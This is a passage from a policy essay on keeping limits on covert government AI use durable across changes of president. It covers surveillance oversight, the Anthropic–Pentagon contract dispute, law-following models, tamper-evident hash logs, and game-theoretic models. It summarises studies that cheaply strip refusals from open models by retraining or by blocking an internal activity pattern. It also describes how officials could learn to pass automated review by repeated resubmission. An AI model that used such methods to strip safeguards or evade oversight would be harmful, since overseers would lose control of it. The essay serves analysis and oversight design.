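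The rules may also have discouraged useful searches. Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general that agents had become too reluctant to search and might miss a threat.

### Searches that nobody counted

The figures cover only what the FBI recorded as a search. FBI analysts had a filter that could narrow a search's results to the messages of particular people, including Americans. In February 2025 the Justice Department told the surveillance court that searches made with this filter had gone uncounted, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*, which relays a report by *Wired*. The FBI switched the filter off in March 2025 and restored it after changes. The Brennan Center, a legal research group that wants stricter rules, says instead that the FBI moved to a similar tool.

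On 17 March 2026 the court reportedly ruled that narrowing results to one American's messages is itself a search. It ordered the agencies to rebuild their filters but approved another year of collection. The Brennan Center argues that all the 2025 figures are therefore incomplete, including those of the CIA and NSA, which reportedly used similar tools. That seems right if the press accounts are accurate, but nobody outside the government can say how many searches are missing, so counting them could change the trend slightly or a great deal.

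A statute is supposed to make this kind of reinterpretation harder. Agencies had accepted strict rules for "searches" and then interpreted the word narrowly. Eight days after the ruling, officials claimed 98.9% compliance in a fact sheet. That figure could be accurate for the recorded searches and still mislead. The same day, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said there had been "zero evidence of intentional abuse" since the 2024 reforms (Office of Rep. Himes, 2026). The Justice Department apparently did not give Congress the ruling until April.

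The public learned of the ruling from the *New York Times* on 9 April, as The American Prospect points out. The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, one from each party, asked for it to be published by 15 May, without success. The law gave the government until 13 September to declassify the ruling or publish a summary. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reported in late October that the government had done neither and that the Justice Department was appealing. Missing a publication deadline should have a consequence, such as suspending the disputed tool until the ruling comes out.

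Senator Ron Wyden raised a different concern in a letter to colleagues (Wyden, 2026). He wrote that searches in the category that includes politicians, activists and journalists more than tripled in 2025, and that the FBI had refused to explain why. He gave no numbers, so the rise may have started from a small base. But a low total can hide a change in whom the government searches for, which is what an outsider would most want to know after a new president takes office.

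Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026 after the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218. Collection continued because the statute keeps the court's yearly approval in force until it expires, in this case in March 2027. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. A drafter who wants an AI power to end on a certain date should ensure that approvals granted under it also end then.

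### Removing the people who check

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including the Defense Department's. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that he had broken the law. She declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, because he could give the notice and dismiss them again.

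Three days after those dismissals, Trump removed the privacy board's three Democratic members, leaving it with one member and no quorum. Two of the three sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton held their removal unlawful. An appeals court suspended his decision that July while the government appealed, which kept them out of office. One of the two was Edward Felten, a computer scientist and the sort of reviewer a board looking at AI would need.

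The offices kept working after the dismissals. The Justice Department's inspector general published the critical review of FBI searches nine months later, and the privacy board's staff produced their own report on Section 702 in 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) presents the staff report as a strong case for renewing the law. But staff without a functioning board have less standing to challenge a president, and an inspector general who has seen 17 colleagues dismissed may choose safer subjects.

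An administration can also weaken a watchdog by reorganising it. The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing, created in 2020 to check these searches, always had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 the bureau told its staff that the office would become part of another division and lose its senior post. The inspector general warned in a review that continued outside oversight was essential, and that one good year was not enough to conclude that the FBI's problems were over.

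Trump had previously dismissed an inspector general over a specific disclosure. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld the complaint from Congress, but Michael Atkinson, the intelligence agencies' inspector general, told the congressional intelligence committees that it existed. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020, but by then the information had reached members of Congress, whom the president could not dismiss.

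Congress could require inspectors general to send findings about covert AI use to the intelligence committees and the agency head at the same time. It could also require that a deputy from the career staff automatically take over after an inspector general is dismissed, until the Senate confirms a successor. The president could still remove an inspector general but would gain less by doing so.

### Asking a judge first

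Courts are very slow to review secret activity afterwards, and most people under secret surveillance never get a ruling. Police arrested Agron Hasbajrami at a New York airport in 2011, and he learned only after pleading guilty that Section 702 surveillance had supplied evidence against him. In a decision unsealed in January 2025, a judge held that the warrantless searches in his case were unconstitutional, Common Dreams reported in *Boosting Reform Calls, Judge Finds FISA Section 702 Backdoor Searches Unconstitutional*.

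Approval in advance avoids the delay, but judges have to rely on what the agency tells them. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general examined 29 FBI applications for national security wiretaps and found fault with all of them, according to Axios' *DOJ watchdog finds flaws in FISA process beyond Carter Page application* (2020). The surveillance court can still get agencies to change their rules by refusing a request. In February 2025 it denied a new Section 702 request aimed at drug traffickers because the CIA's and NSA's rules didn't protect Americans' information well enough. The agencies rewrote the rules, and the court approved the request in April.

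No American judge approves covert action. The United Kingdom comes closer to requiring judicial approval. Since 2018 a minister who signs a warrant for interception or hacking has generally needed a judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, to approve it before it takes effect. In urgent cases the warrant can take effect first, and the commissioner decides within three working days. The prime minister appoints the chief commissioner for a fixed term but normally cannot dismiss him without a vote in both houses of Parliament. The system has outlasted several prime ministers and a change of governing party.

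Since May 2018, the Dutch intelligence services have needed advance approval from a three-member board, the TIB, to use their most intrusive powers. The board's decisions are binding. It has typically refused a few requests in every hundred, and the British commissioners fewer, according to the annual figures both countries publish. A low refusal rate can mean that reviewers are too trusting or that agencies no longer submit weak requests. The rate alone is not enough to tell which, but published reasons for refusals help.

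One British case shows how approval can fail. By 2016, senior staff at MI5, the domestic security service, knew it had serious problems with how it stored and deleted people's data. The approval system did not uncover these problems, and MI5 did not properly tell the commissioners about them until 2019, so ministers and judges had gone on approving warrants on the basis of false assurances. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had acted unlawfully.

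The Dutch board, the TIB, faced a dispute that will be familiar to anyone planning to use AI agents. The services complained that hackers switch servers too quickly for them to seek new approval each time. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 moved some of the checking in such cases from the TIB to another body, which watches operations as they run and can order them to stop. Bert Hubert, the board's technical expert, had resigned over the plan in 2022 because he thought it would leave the board unable to assess technical risks before an operation began.

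The Dutch compromise is probably the better model for an AI agent that picks its next target within minutes, if the inspectors have live access and enough engineers. A judge could approve the list of networks and the permitted damage in advance, and the inspectors could monitor whether the agent stayed within those limits.

These systems also leave gaps. British agencies can carry out other secret acts abroad with only a minister's authorisation, which the commissioners review later. Approval mostly covers how an agency obtains data or enters a computer, and much less what a model then does with the data. Privacy International concluded that British agencies probably use AI to map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. It also concluded that the government still exempts them from many of its AI rules.

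### Fewer witnesses and longer logs

The NSA's 2001 programme needed lawyers to certify it, analysts to read the results and technicians to connect equipment at phone companies. Any of them could object. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, gave privacy lawyers documents about the NSA's equipment in a San Francisco exchange. If a model does most of the analysts' and technicians' work, fewer people will know enough to refuse or report anything.

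Covert use of AI is harder to detect when fewer people know about it. Suppose each insider independently has a 1% chance of raising the alarm in a given year. With 500 insiders, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%. With 20, it is about 18%. In practice insiders influence one another, so their choices aren't independent, and a small team chosen for loyalty might be even less likely to speak up. A model won't alert the press, and it will refuse an unlawful task only if someone has built that limit into it.

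In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (2026), an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation told a House subcommittee that many safeguards had relied on how much work it took to follow one person. AI can assemble a detailed profile from purchased data and intercepted messages with very little labour. He also warned that officials may approve a model's conclusions without checking them, and that government and company secrecy together could keep auditors from seeing the mistakes.

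Logs are the main advantage that AI offers an inspector. An agency can record every instruction an AI agent receives, every file it opens and every command it sends. People rarely leave such a complete record, and some destroy what they have, as the CIA did with its interrogation tapes. Nobody could produce a written order to destroy the CIA's shellfish toxin. With a good log, an inspector who arrives after an inauguration could reconstruct an operation even if everyone involved has left.

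The FBI's filters let analysts reach Americans' messages without recording a search. An AI agent might cause a similar problem by reading hundreds of Americans' messages to answer a question about a foreigner, even though no one named an American. A restraint should therefore require a record whenever a model opens or summarises an American's communications, whatever the instruction was.

Inspectors also have to read the logs. If each entry takes five minutes, reviewing the FBI's 7,413 search terms from 2025 would take about 620 hours, which a few people could manage. Reviewing a million searches by AI agents would take 83,000 hours, a year of full-time work for more than 40 people. Inspectors will need AI tools to pick out suspicious entries, and those tools should not come from the agency under review.

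The agency should not hold the only copy of the log either. It could send each entry, as it is made, to a system run by the inspector general that would reveal any later deletion. This second copy would be a new target for foreign spies, so it might have to leave out sources' names. It would also not record an operation that officials ran entirely outside the logged system, which an insider would still have to report.

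### Looking for traces from outside

Researchers, journalists and foreign governments have no access to such logs. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) tested an alternative, which is to look for AI-written text in documents governments publish. They collected 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese official sources and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates how much of a text a model wrote. They used documents from 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, as a baseline.

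The baseline was close to zero for every source. By early 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. Averaged across sources, the detector flagged about 5% of the American text and 7% of the Chinese. The US Army's journal *Military Review* scored 10%, while releases from the White House science office showed no sign of AI, though the 2026 sample contained only five. The highest Chinese score, 13%, came from the regulator that writes many of the country's AI rules.

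Atkinson and O'Bryan proposed the method partly because the public lists of American agencies' AI uses exclude the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security work generally. The test is inexpensive, and anyone can repeat it. But detectors make mistakes, an author can disguise AI writing, and Pangram has had little independent testing on Chinese. Pangram also helped fund the study. The researchers recommended treating a rising score as a reason to look further, and warned that careless reporting could lead to false accusations or encourage rivals to speed up.

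The method can reveal very little about secret uses. An agency does not publish the instructions it gives a hacking agent, and a general who drafts an essay with a chatbot may have nothing to do with covert operations. A high score for *Military Review* suggests that some of its contributors are comfortable with AI, but that is not evidence about sabotage.

Other public traces may be more useful. Atkinson and O'Bryan recall that in 1954 the economist Armen Alchian worked out from share prices that the new hydrogen bomb used lithium. Large AI systems need chips, electricity and data centres, which agencies mostly buy from companies. Privacy International found reports of a British contract with Amazon to host intelligence data, and of a £330 million increase for a government fund that invests in security technology. Outsiders can learn from purchases like these how much computing power an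 agency is acquiring, but the supplier is much better placed to see what the agency does with it.

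## Placing limits in supplier contracts and in the models

The company that supplies a frontier model does not change when the presidency does, and it may know more about an agency's use of AI than any other outsider. It can refuse to sell, limit the model's use by contract, or train the model to decline certain tasks. These limits don't depend on a president's promise, but they end if the government replaces the supplier, as the Pentagon set out to do with Anthropic in 2026.

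### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In negotiations over how the military could deploy its Claude models, the company sought assurances that they would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop both limits, and it refused.

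On 3 March Hegseth used two laws to bar Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain, including from contractors' work for the department. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two laws define a supply chain risk differently. Section 3252 of Title 10 concerns the danger that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system, while Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 procurement act, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person".

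Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the Title 10 designation in March and struck it down in August. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

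On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under Title 41 by two votes to one, and the Pentagon needed only one designation to stand. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises two incidents that the government cited. In one, researchers at an agency put questions to Claude that it would not answer. In the other, Anthropic objected that an operation the military might carry out would breach the company's usage terms. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that the law does not require a hostile motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that it did.

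By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges also excused the Pentagon for skipping procedures the law requires before a designation, calling the failure harmless.

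Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, and the court had not ruled by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, but on thin evidence, namely three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive.

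In September, while the litigation was still under way, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). It had used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran, even after the talks collapsed. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, saying on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". Anthropic estimated that its refusal cost it billions of dollars in business, but the Pentagon still had access to frontier AI.

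The two limits would also not have restricted most covert action. Neither stops the CIA from running false personas abroad, or a military unit from sabotaging a foreign port if an officer approves each step. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, relaying Al Jazeera, reports that the military used Claude in the January operation that captured Nicolás Maduro. If these press reports are accurate, that use would not obviously have breached either limit.

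### Terms that other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work at the end of February, just after Anthropic's talks failed. OpenAI said at the time that the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes. The contract barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the all-lawful-purposes standard too. The full contracts are not public, and the parties may have amended them since.

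OpenAI's weapons clause adds few restrictions to those in the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons, which bans no category of weapon outright. If "policy" in the clause means whatever policy is in force at the time, a new defence secretary could also loosen the contract by rewriting the directive. OpenAI maintained that the contract fixed the rules as they stood at signing. A drafter who wants that result should copy the rules into the contract rather than refer to them.

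OpenAI also said that it would run the models from its own cloud, keep control of its safety filters and assign staff with security clearances to the work. Those arrangements may matter more than the contract's wording, because they could let the company notice a breach. A supplier that hands over a model for use on a sealed government network has to rely on the agency's account of how the model is used.

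### How NSPM-11 weakens a supplier's refusal

President Trump's 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, bars companies from disabling or altering military models without approval. A supplier that discovers a forbidden use can therefore no longer switch the model off or quietly send an update that makes it refuse.

Under the clause on ending contracts, a supplier that keeps objecting to particular uses may lose all its government work. The order to obtain models from several companies makes each objection easier for the government to ignore.

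The rule against disabling models has a reasonable purpose. Soldiers could die if a model stopped working during a rescue because the supplier had gone bankrupt or quarrelled with an official. But the government could get the same protection from a contract that required the supplier to keep the service running through a long notice period.

Congress could also replace the supplier's veto with a protected right to tell the intelligence committees whenever an agency asks for a limit to be removed or the supplier finds evidence of a breach. The supplier could no longer stop an operation, but members of Congress would find out if an administration dropped a limit. Companies might stay silent to protect their contracts, so the law should make these reports compulsory.

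A later president could withdraw NSPM-11 but would have little reason to give suppliers their power back. A company's resolve can also weaken. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and its new shareholders may be less willing to give up defence work.

### Whether a company should decide

The government makes the practical complaint that it cannot rely on a product whose maker forbids its main uses. Michael said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who supplies the Pentagon if not weapons developers. He described much broader restrictions than the two limits at the centre of the negotiations.

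The objection that such limits are undemocratic is stronger. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive whose company refuses to help with an operation that Congress has funded. Some companies would also use a veto badly. A supplier with large sales in a hostile country might refuse to help against that country and call the refusal a matter of principle.

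Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted in February that the Pentagon makes military decisions. But he argued that current models were too unreliable to run weapons without human control, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. In court, the company has focused on its punishment. It argues in its October petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

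Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials backed Anthropic and urged the court to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

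The government is right that a company should not be able to halt a lawful operation halfway through. But Anthropic mostly wanted two limits agreed in advance, and the Pentagon could have rejected those by buying from another supplier. Barring other contractors from using Claude in their defence work goes further than declining to buy, and it also shows every other AI company what it may lose by refusing.

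The ruling will outlast the officials who won it, unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could use the law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational requirements. A future secretary from either party could do so. The best reply to the complaint about unelected companies is for elected legislators to write the limits and require every supplier to build them in.

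### Models that refuse illegal orders

Building a limit into a model may be no safer for the supplier than putting it in the contract. The D.C. Circuit's majority concluded that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. So a trained refusal could become grounds for excluding the company, unless a statute requires the refusal.

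Such a statute could require law-following AI, which developers would train to refuse illegal orders, even from the official in charge. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, has argued for this approach. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026), he starts from how human staff restrain a president. Soldiers and civil servants have a duty to obey the law, and they risk prison or a ruined reputation if they break it. A model has no career to protect, and one obedient model could replace a whole department.

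O'Keefe concedes the main weakness, which is that no legislature can write a rule for every situation and a capable model will be good at finding gaps. A system that only follows the law cannot stop anyone from exploiting a loophole, because loopholes "remain legal by definition".

Secret operations make this weakness worse, because the government's own lawyers would often be the ones telling the model what the law means. If a model had accepted the Justice Department's secret 2002 opinion on torture, it would have helped with the interrogations. Relying on its own reading instead would have meant overruling the department, which few governments would tolerate. Foreign law is a further problem. Sabotaging a port is almost certainly a crime in the country that owns it, but a model that followed only American law would help once the president had signed a finding.

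An official can also hide the facts from the model. A law-following model might require the finding that authorizes an operation before it would stop a foreign port's cranes. But it would probably agree to test some crane software for flaws, and another copy of the model could then use the results.

Law-following AI should work better against officials who act without approval than against a president who gives it. The CIA chemist who kept shellfish toxin after Nixon's order had no approval he could have shown. A hacking agent that refused to run without a current presidential finding and an approved list of networks would stop many unapproved operations, if it could check that the documents were genuine.

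To address loopholes, O'Keefe proposes that Congress judge each system as a whole. A law would ban AI from certain sensitive government functions by default. To lift the ban for a system, the president would have to describe its models, safeguards, users and permitted changes, and Congress would have to pass an ordinary law. Officials who deliberately used an unapproved system, and vendors who deliberately helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. A new president would inherit a specific approved system and could not replace it with a more obedient one without another vote in Congress.

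O'Keefe suggests mostly domestic functions, such as prosecutions and intelligence gathering. Congress would have to add covert action to the list and handle the details in secret. The larger problem, which he acknowledges, is that Congress is gridlocked and lacks technical staff. He proposes a new office of experts, divided between the parties, to advise it.

### Writing sovereignty into a model's specification

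A model specification, which some companies call a constitution, is a document that sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. Developers use it to guide training, for instance by having people or other models rate the model's answers and rewarding those that follow the specification. This makes the intended behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it.

Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to the specifications of American models. The United States has already promised to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and, to China, in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972. A model that followed this principle would refuse to help bring down a foreign government.

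Patell and Guest think that such a clause would send a useful signal even if American officials could get round it fairly easily. The government could strengthen the signal by changing specifications only through a public process, auditing any removal of a limit and giving only a few people access to the unrestricted version. A new administration that wanted to drop the clause would then have to do so openly or break the government's own procedure.

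Most covert action violates another country's sovereignty in some way. If a clause against such violations were applied literally, the CIA could hardly use the model for covert work, and it would buy another model or ask for a version without the clause. If the clause had an exception for authorised operations, it would permit nearly everything that worries foreign governments. A narrower rule seems more realistic. It could name acts that the government is willing to give up for good, such as disabling hospitals or interfering with another country's control of its nuclear weapons.

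Foreign governments would have trouble checking even a narrow rule. They would have to confirm that known models followed it and that no secret model existed without it. Patell and Guest point out that the first check requires technology that is still immature, and that the second might require tracking large amounts of computing power to rule out hidden data centres.

### Retraining or replacing the model

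A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever holds them can train it further. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to remove most of the refusals from a large version of Llama 2, a model that Meta had released publicly. The following year, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open models and found that refusal depended on a single pattern in each model's internal activity. Blocking that pattern largely stopped the refusals without retraining.

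Patell and Guest cite both experiments and conclude that the government might have to prove that a model originally had a limit and that nobody had altered it since. A frontier model would cost more to retrain than Llama 2 did, but the expense would be small for an intelligence agency.

The supplier can prevent this by keeping the weights on its own servers, as long as it doesn't remove the limit itself. But an agency may not want a private company to see its instructions, and NSPM-11 discourages arrangements in which a supplier can alter or disable a model. An agency that cannot get the best model's weights can also download and retrain a slightly weaker model that its developer has released publicly.

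Even if no one alters a limit trained into a model, it lasts only as long as that model stays in use. Developers release new models every few months, and having trained the limit into one model does not oblige a developer to train it into the next.

Patell and Guest consider a speculative solution. Models already help to build their successors, so developers might train each model to help only if the next one will keep the limit. Nobody knows how to make such a commitment reliable over many generations. It could also be dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct a model that turns out to have bad goals, and the same technique could lock in a malicious rule as firmly as a good one. A law requiring every new model to have the limit before an agency may use it would be more conventional and safer.

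### Logs that reveal tampering

If the government can retrain a model in secret, someone outside the agency needs a way to discover it. A tamper-evident log can help because it makes changes to its records visible, though it doesn't prevent them.

Such a log usually relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If an official deletes an instruction from March, the hash in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it. Correcting that hash would change the entry that contains it, so the hash in the following entry would no longer match either, and so on through the rest of the log.

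An official who controlled the whole log could delete an entry and recalculate every later hash, leaving no sign of the change in the log. The method therefore works only if someone else holds a hash from before the deletion to compare. In a log for covert AI, each entry should record the instruction, the approval it relied on and a hash of the model's weights. An inspector who found that the weights had changed could then ask who had retrained the model and why.

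The choice of holder matters most when the administration changes. A copy held by the inspector general is not enough, because the president can dismiss the inspector general, so at least one holder should be outside the executive branch. A hash reveals nothing useful about the operation, so the agency could send one every hour to the intelligence committees, a court and the supplier with little risk to secrecy. Sending hashes on a fixed schedule would also hide how busy the agents were. If the outgoing administration deposited a final hash on the morning of the inauguration, neither it nor the new administration could later change the earlier record without being detected.

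Fewer people should see the full entries. The agency could store an encrypted second copy and divide the key among the inspector general and the two leaders of an intelligence committee, so that none of them could open it alone. A president might object that this gives Congress too much control over secret files. The committees could respond by withholding money for AI agents until the agency accepted the arrangement.

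Hashes cannot reveal an operation that nobody logged, but auditors could look for one by comparing the log with the computing time the agency paid for. If its chips ran for 10,000 hours in a month and the log accounted for only 6,000, someone would have to explain the other 4,000.

### Peterson's model of inherited rules

Detailed rules and records can also help an official who wants to get round them. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026), Andrew Peterson of the University of Poitiers built a formal model of this danger. It has three stages:

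1. Lawmakers and agencies set safeguards that change slowly. These determine how many versions of a decision officials can submit for review, how separate the reviewers are from the people who carry decisions out, and how quickly somebody can reverse a bad decision.
2. Under pressure to save time or money, agencies decide how much of their work to send through AI-assisted review, which Peterson calls scale. They also decide how standardised the review will be, which he calls codification. More scale requires more codification, because people cannot examine every doubtful case.
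3. A new leader inherits the system. There is some chance that this leader wants to weaken the limits on executive power.

Such a leader can either break the rules openly and hope that nobody can stop it, or exploit cases where the law is unclear by submitting a plan for review and revising it until it passes. Peterson calls the line between plans that pass and plans that get flagged the "alignment surface". If that line doesn't move, officials can learn where it is.

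In the main version of the model, the chance that the leader succeeds while passing every review is 1 − e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + ηxs. The variable *x* is scale, *s* is codification, μ₀ is the risk without any standardised review, and η gets smaller as safeguards get stronger. If F₀ is the chance that open rule-breaking succeeds, the chance that at least one of the two methods succeeds is 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−μ).

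Codification lowers F₀, because clear rules and good records make violations easier to spot and challenge. Later rules help less than the first ones. But codification also raises μ, because officials learn from consistent answers what will pass. Beyond some point, further codification adds more risk than protection.

Suppose an agency sends half its decisions through AI review, so *x* is 0.5. Let η be 1 and μ₀ be 0.05. Open rule-breaking succeeds 60% of the time if there is no codification, and its chance falls according to the formula 0.6e^(−4s). These numbers are invented, but they show how the risk falls and then rises:

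| Codification | Open rule-breaking succeeds | Abuse that passes review succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 60% | 5% | 62% |
| Moderate (0.42) | 11% | 23% | 32% |
| Complete (1) | 1% | 42% | 43% |

The combined risk is lowest when codification is about 0.42. An agency that standardised everything would nearly eliminate open violations but be less safe overall.

The model also gives a limit on scale. If the public will accept at most a 25% chance of abuse that passes review, the agency can send about 57% of its decisions through the system with moderate codification, but only about 24% with complete codification. The agency in the example sends 50%, which is within the limit for moderate codification and well over the limit for complete codification.

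One objection is that clearer rules leave fewer unclear cases to exploit. Peterson accepts this and shows that more codification need not increase the risk if the grey area shrinks fast enough. In his model, better records for overseers always reduce the risk and more predictable feedback for insiders always increases it, though reforms often combine the two.

That distinction is a reason to keep detailed logs, as long as officials can't use the review system to practice getting harmful plans approved. If each attempt had a 1% chance of producing a harmful plan that passed and lasted, the chance of at least one success would be 87% over 200 independent attempts and about 5% over five. An agency should therefore limit resubmissions and send every rejected plan to an inspector, who could notice when officials resubmit the same operation under new descriptions.

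Peterson's model covers civil administration, such as a regulator that a new leader wants to turn against opponents. He did not test it on covert operations, and even for civil agencies he offers predictions rather than data. He measures harm by the loss of democratic checks at home, which is different from the harm of a reckless attack abroad. There are also fewer covert operations than benefit claims or inspections, and lawyers usually review each one separately, so officials have less chance to learn what passes review.

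The comparison would be closer if agencies used an automated legal check to approve thousands of targets for AI agents. A new administration could then describe a civilian port as a military supply route, reword the description until the check accepted it, and reuse that wording for other ports. Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to object before the agents had finished.

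## Estimating whether a restraint will last

People who rely on a restraint usually have to judge whether it will last before an election has tested it. A legislator may need to know whether a president's order is enough, and a foreign government has to decide whether to believe a promise. Both need to know whether a leader who dislikes the restraint would still have a reason to keep it, and how likely such a leader is to take office and end it.

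### A promise as a game between two states

Patell and Guest study the leader's incentives with a simple game. State A, which stands for the United States, is about to gain an AI advantage so large that it could end State B's independence at little risk to itself. State A is either aggressive, and would gain from doing this, or restrained, and would gain nothing. Only State A knows which it is. The game then has three moves:

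1. State A makes a promise of restraint, backed by a cost, *m*, that it will pay if it breaks its word.
2. State B sees the promise and decides whether to attack at once, while it still can. A war costs each side *c*.
3. If State B has held back, State A gets its advantage and decides whether to use it. Using it gives an aggressive State A a gain of V_D, minus *m*, and costs State B V_B, which is more than a war would have cost. If State A leaves the advantage unused, both sides get zero.

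Political scientists call this kind of promise "tying hands", because only a state that breaks its word pays the cost.

At the last move, an aggressive State A's net gain from breaking its promise is V_D − *m*, so it keeps its promise only if *m* is at least V_D. Suppose V_D is 10. If *m* is 6, State A gains 4 by breaking its promise, so it does. If *m* is 12, it would lose 2, so it keeps its promise.

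When *m* is 12, State B can safely hold back without knowing whether State A is aggressive, but when *m* is 6, it has to guess. If State B would lose 5 in a war now and 20 if State A later used its advantage, it should hold back only if it thinks State A is at most 25% likely to be aggressive.

In the basic model, no promise can make State B's decision easier by revealing State A's type. Suppose only restrained states made the promise and State B trusted any state that made it. An aggressive state that stayed silent would face a war and lose 5. If it made the promise, it would avoid the war and later get the greater of 10 − *m* and zero. Either result is better than losing 5, so the aggressive state would make the promise too, and State B would learn nothing from it.

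Patell and Guest find one exception. Some aggressive leaders might be so afraid of leaving an advantage unused that they would rather fight immediately. If *m* is also at least V_D + *c* (15 here), they would refuse to make the promise. A president's refusal of a strong restraint can therefore be more informative than another president's agreement to a weak one.

The game concerns a threat to a country's survival, and most covert operations are much less serious. State B would be more likely to answer a campaign of AI-run false personas with its own campaign than with a war. The same comparison applies, but with smaller numbers.

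### What makes breaking a promise costly

Public embarrassment is the usual source of *m*, but Patell and Guest doubt that it is large enough. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if the country gains from it. A state with overwhelming power may also stop caring what other governments think.

Secrecy reduces the expected penalty further, because officials who break a promise covertly face a penalty only if someone finds out. If the chance of discovery is *q*, the expected penalty is *q* × *m*. With *m* at 12 and an even chance of discovery, the expected penalty is 6, so a president who would gain 10 by cheating has a reason to do it. The chance of discovery would have to be at least 83% to remove that reason.

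Spending money in advance to show good faith does not solve the problem. Suppose a government spends 6 on a new office to supervise covert AI. When it later decides whether to keep its promise, that money is gone either way, so an aggressive government is still 10 better off breaking it. The office helps only if it makes discovery more likely or increases what the government loses by breaking its promise.

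An automatic penalty is more promising because nobody has to decide to impose it after the breach. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep some of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize them if the United States broke its commitment. They acknowledge that this is far outside normal national security policy, and that a penalty large enough to deter an aggressive president might be too large for any president to accept.

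The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran offers a precedent for penalties that take effect by default. If a participant complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany, which had all changed leaders since 2015, used the rule in 2025. The UN restored the sanctions, although Russia and China disputed that this was legal. Congress could similarly pass a law that ends an agency's funding for AI agents unless an inspector certifies each year that the agency has obeyed the restraint.

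### When the people who made the promise have gone

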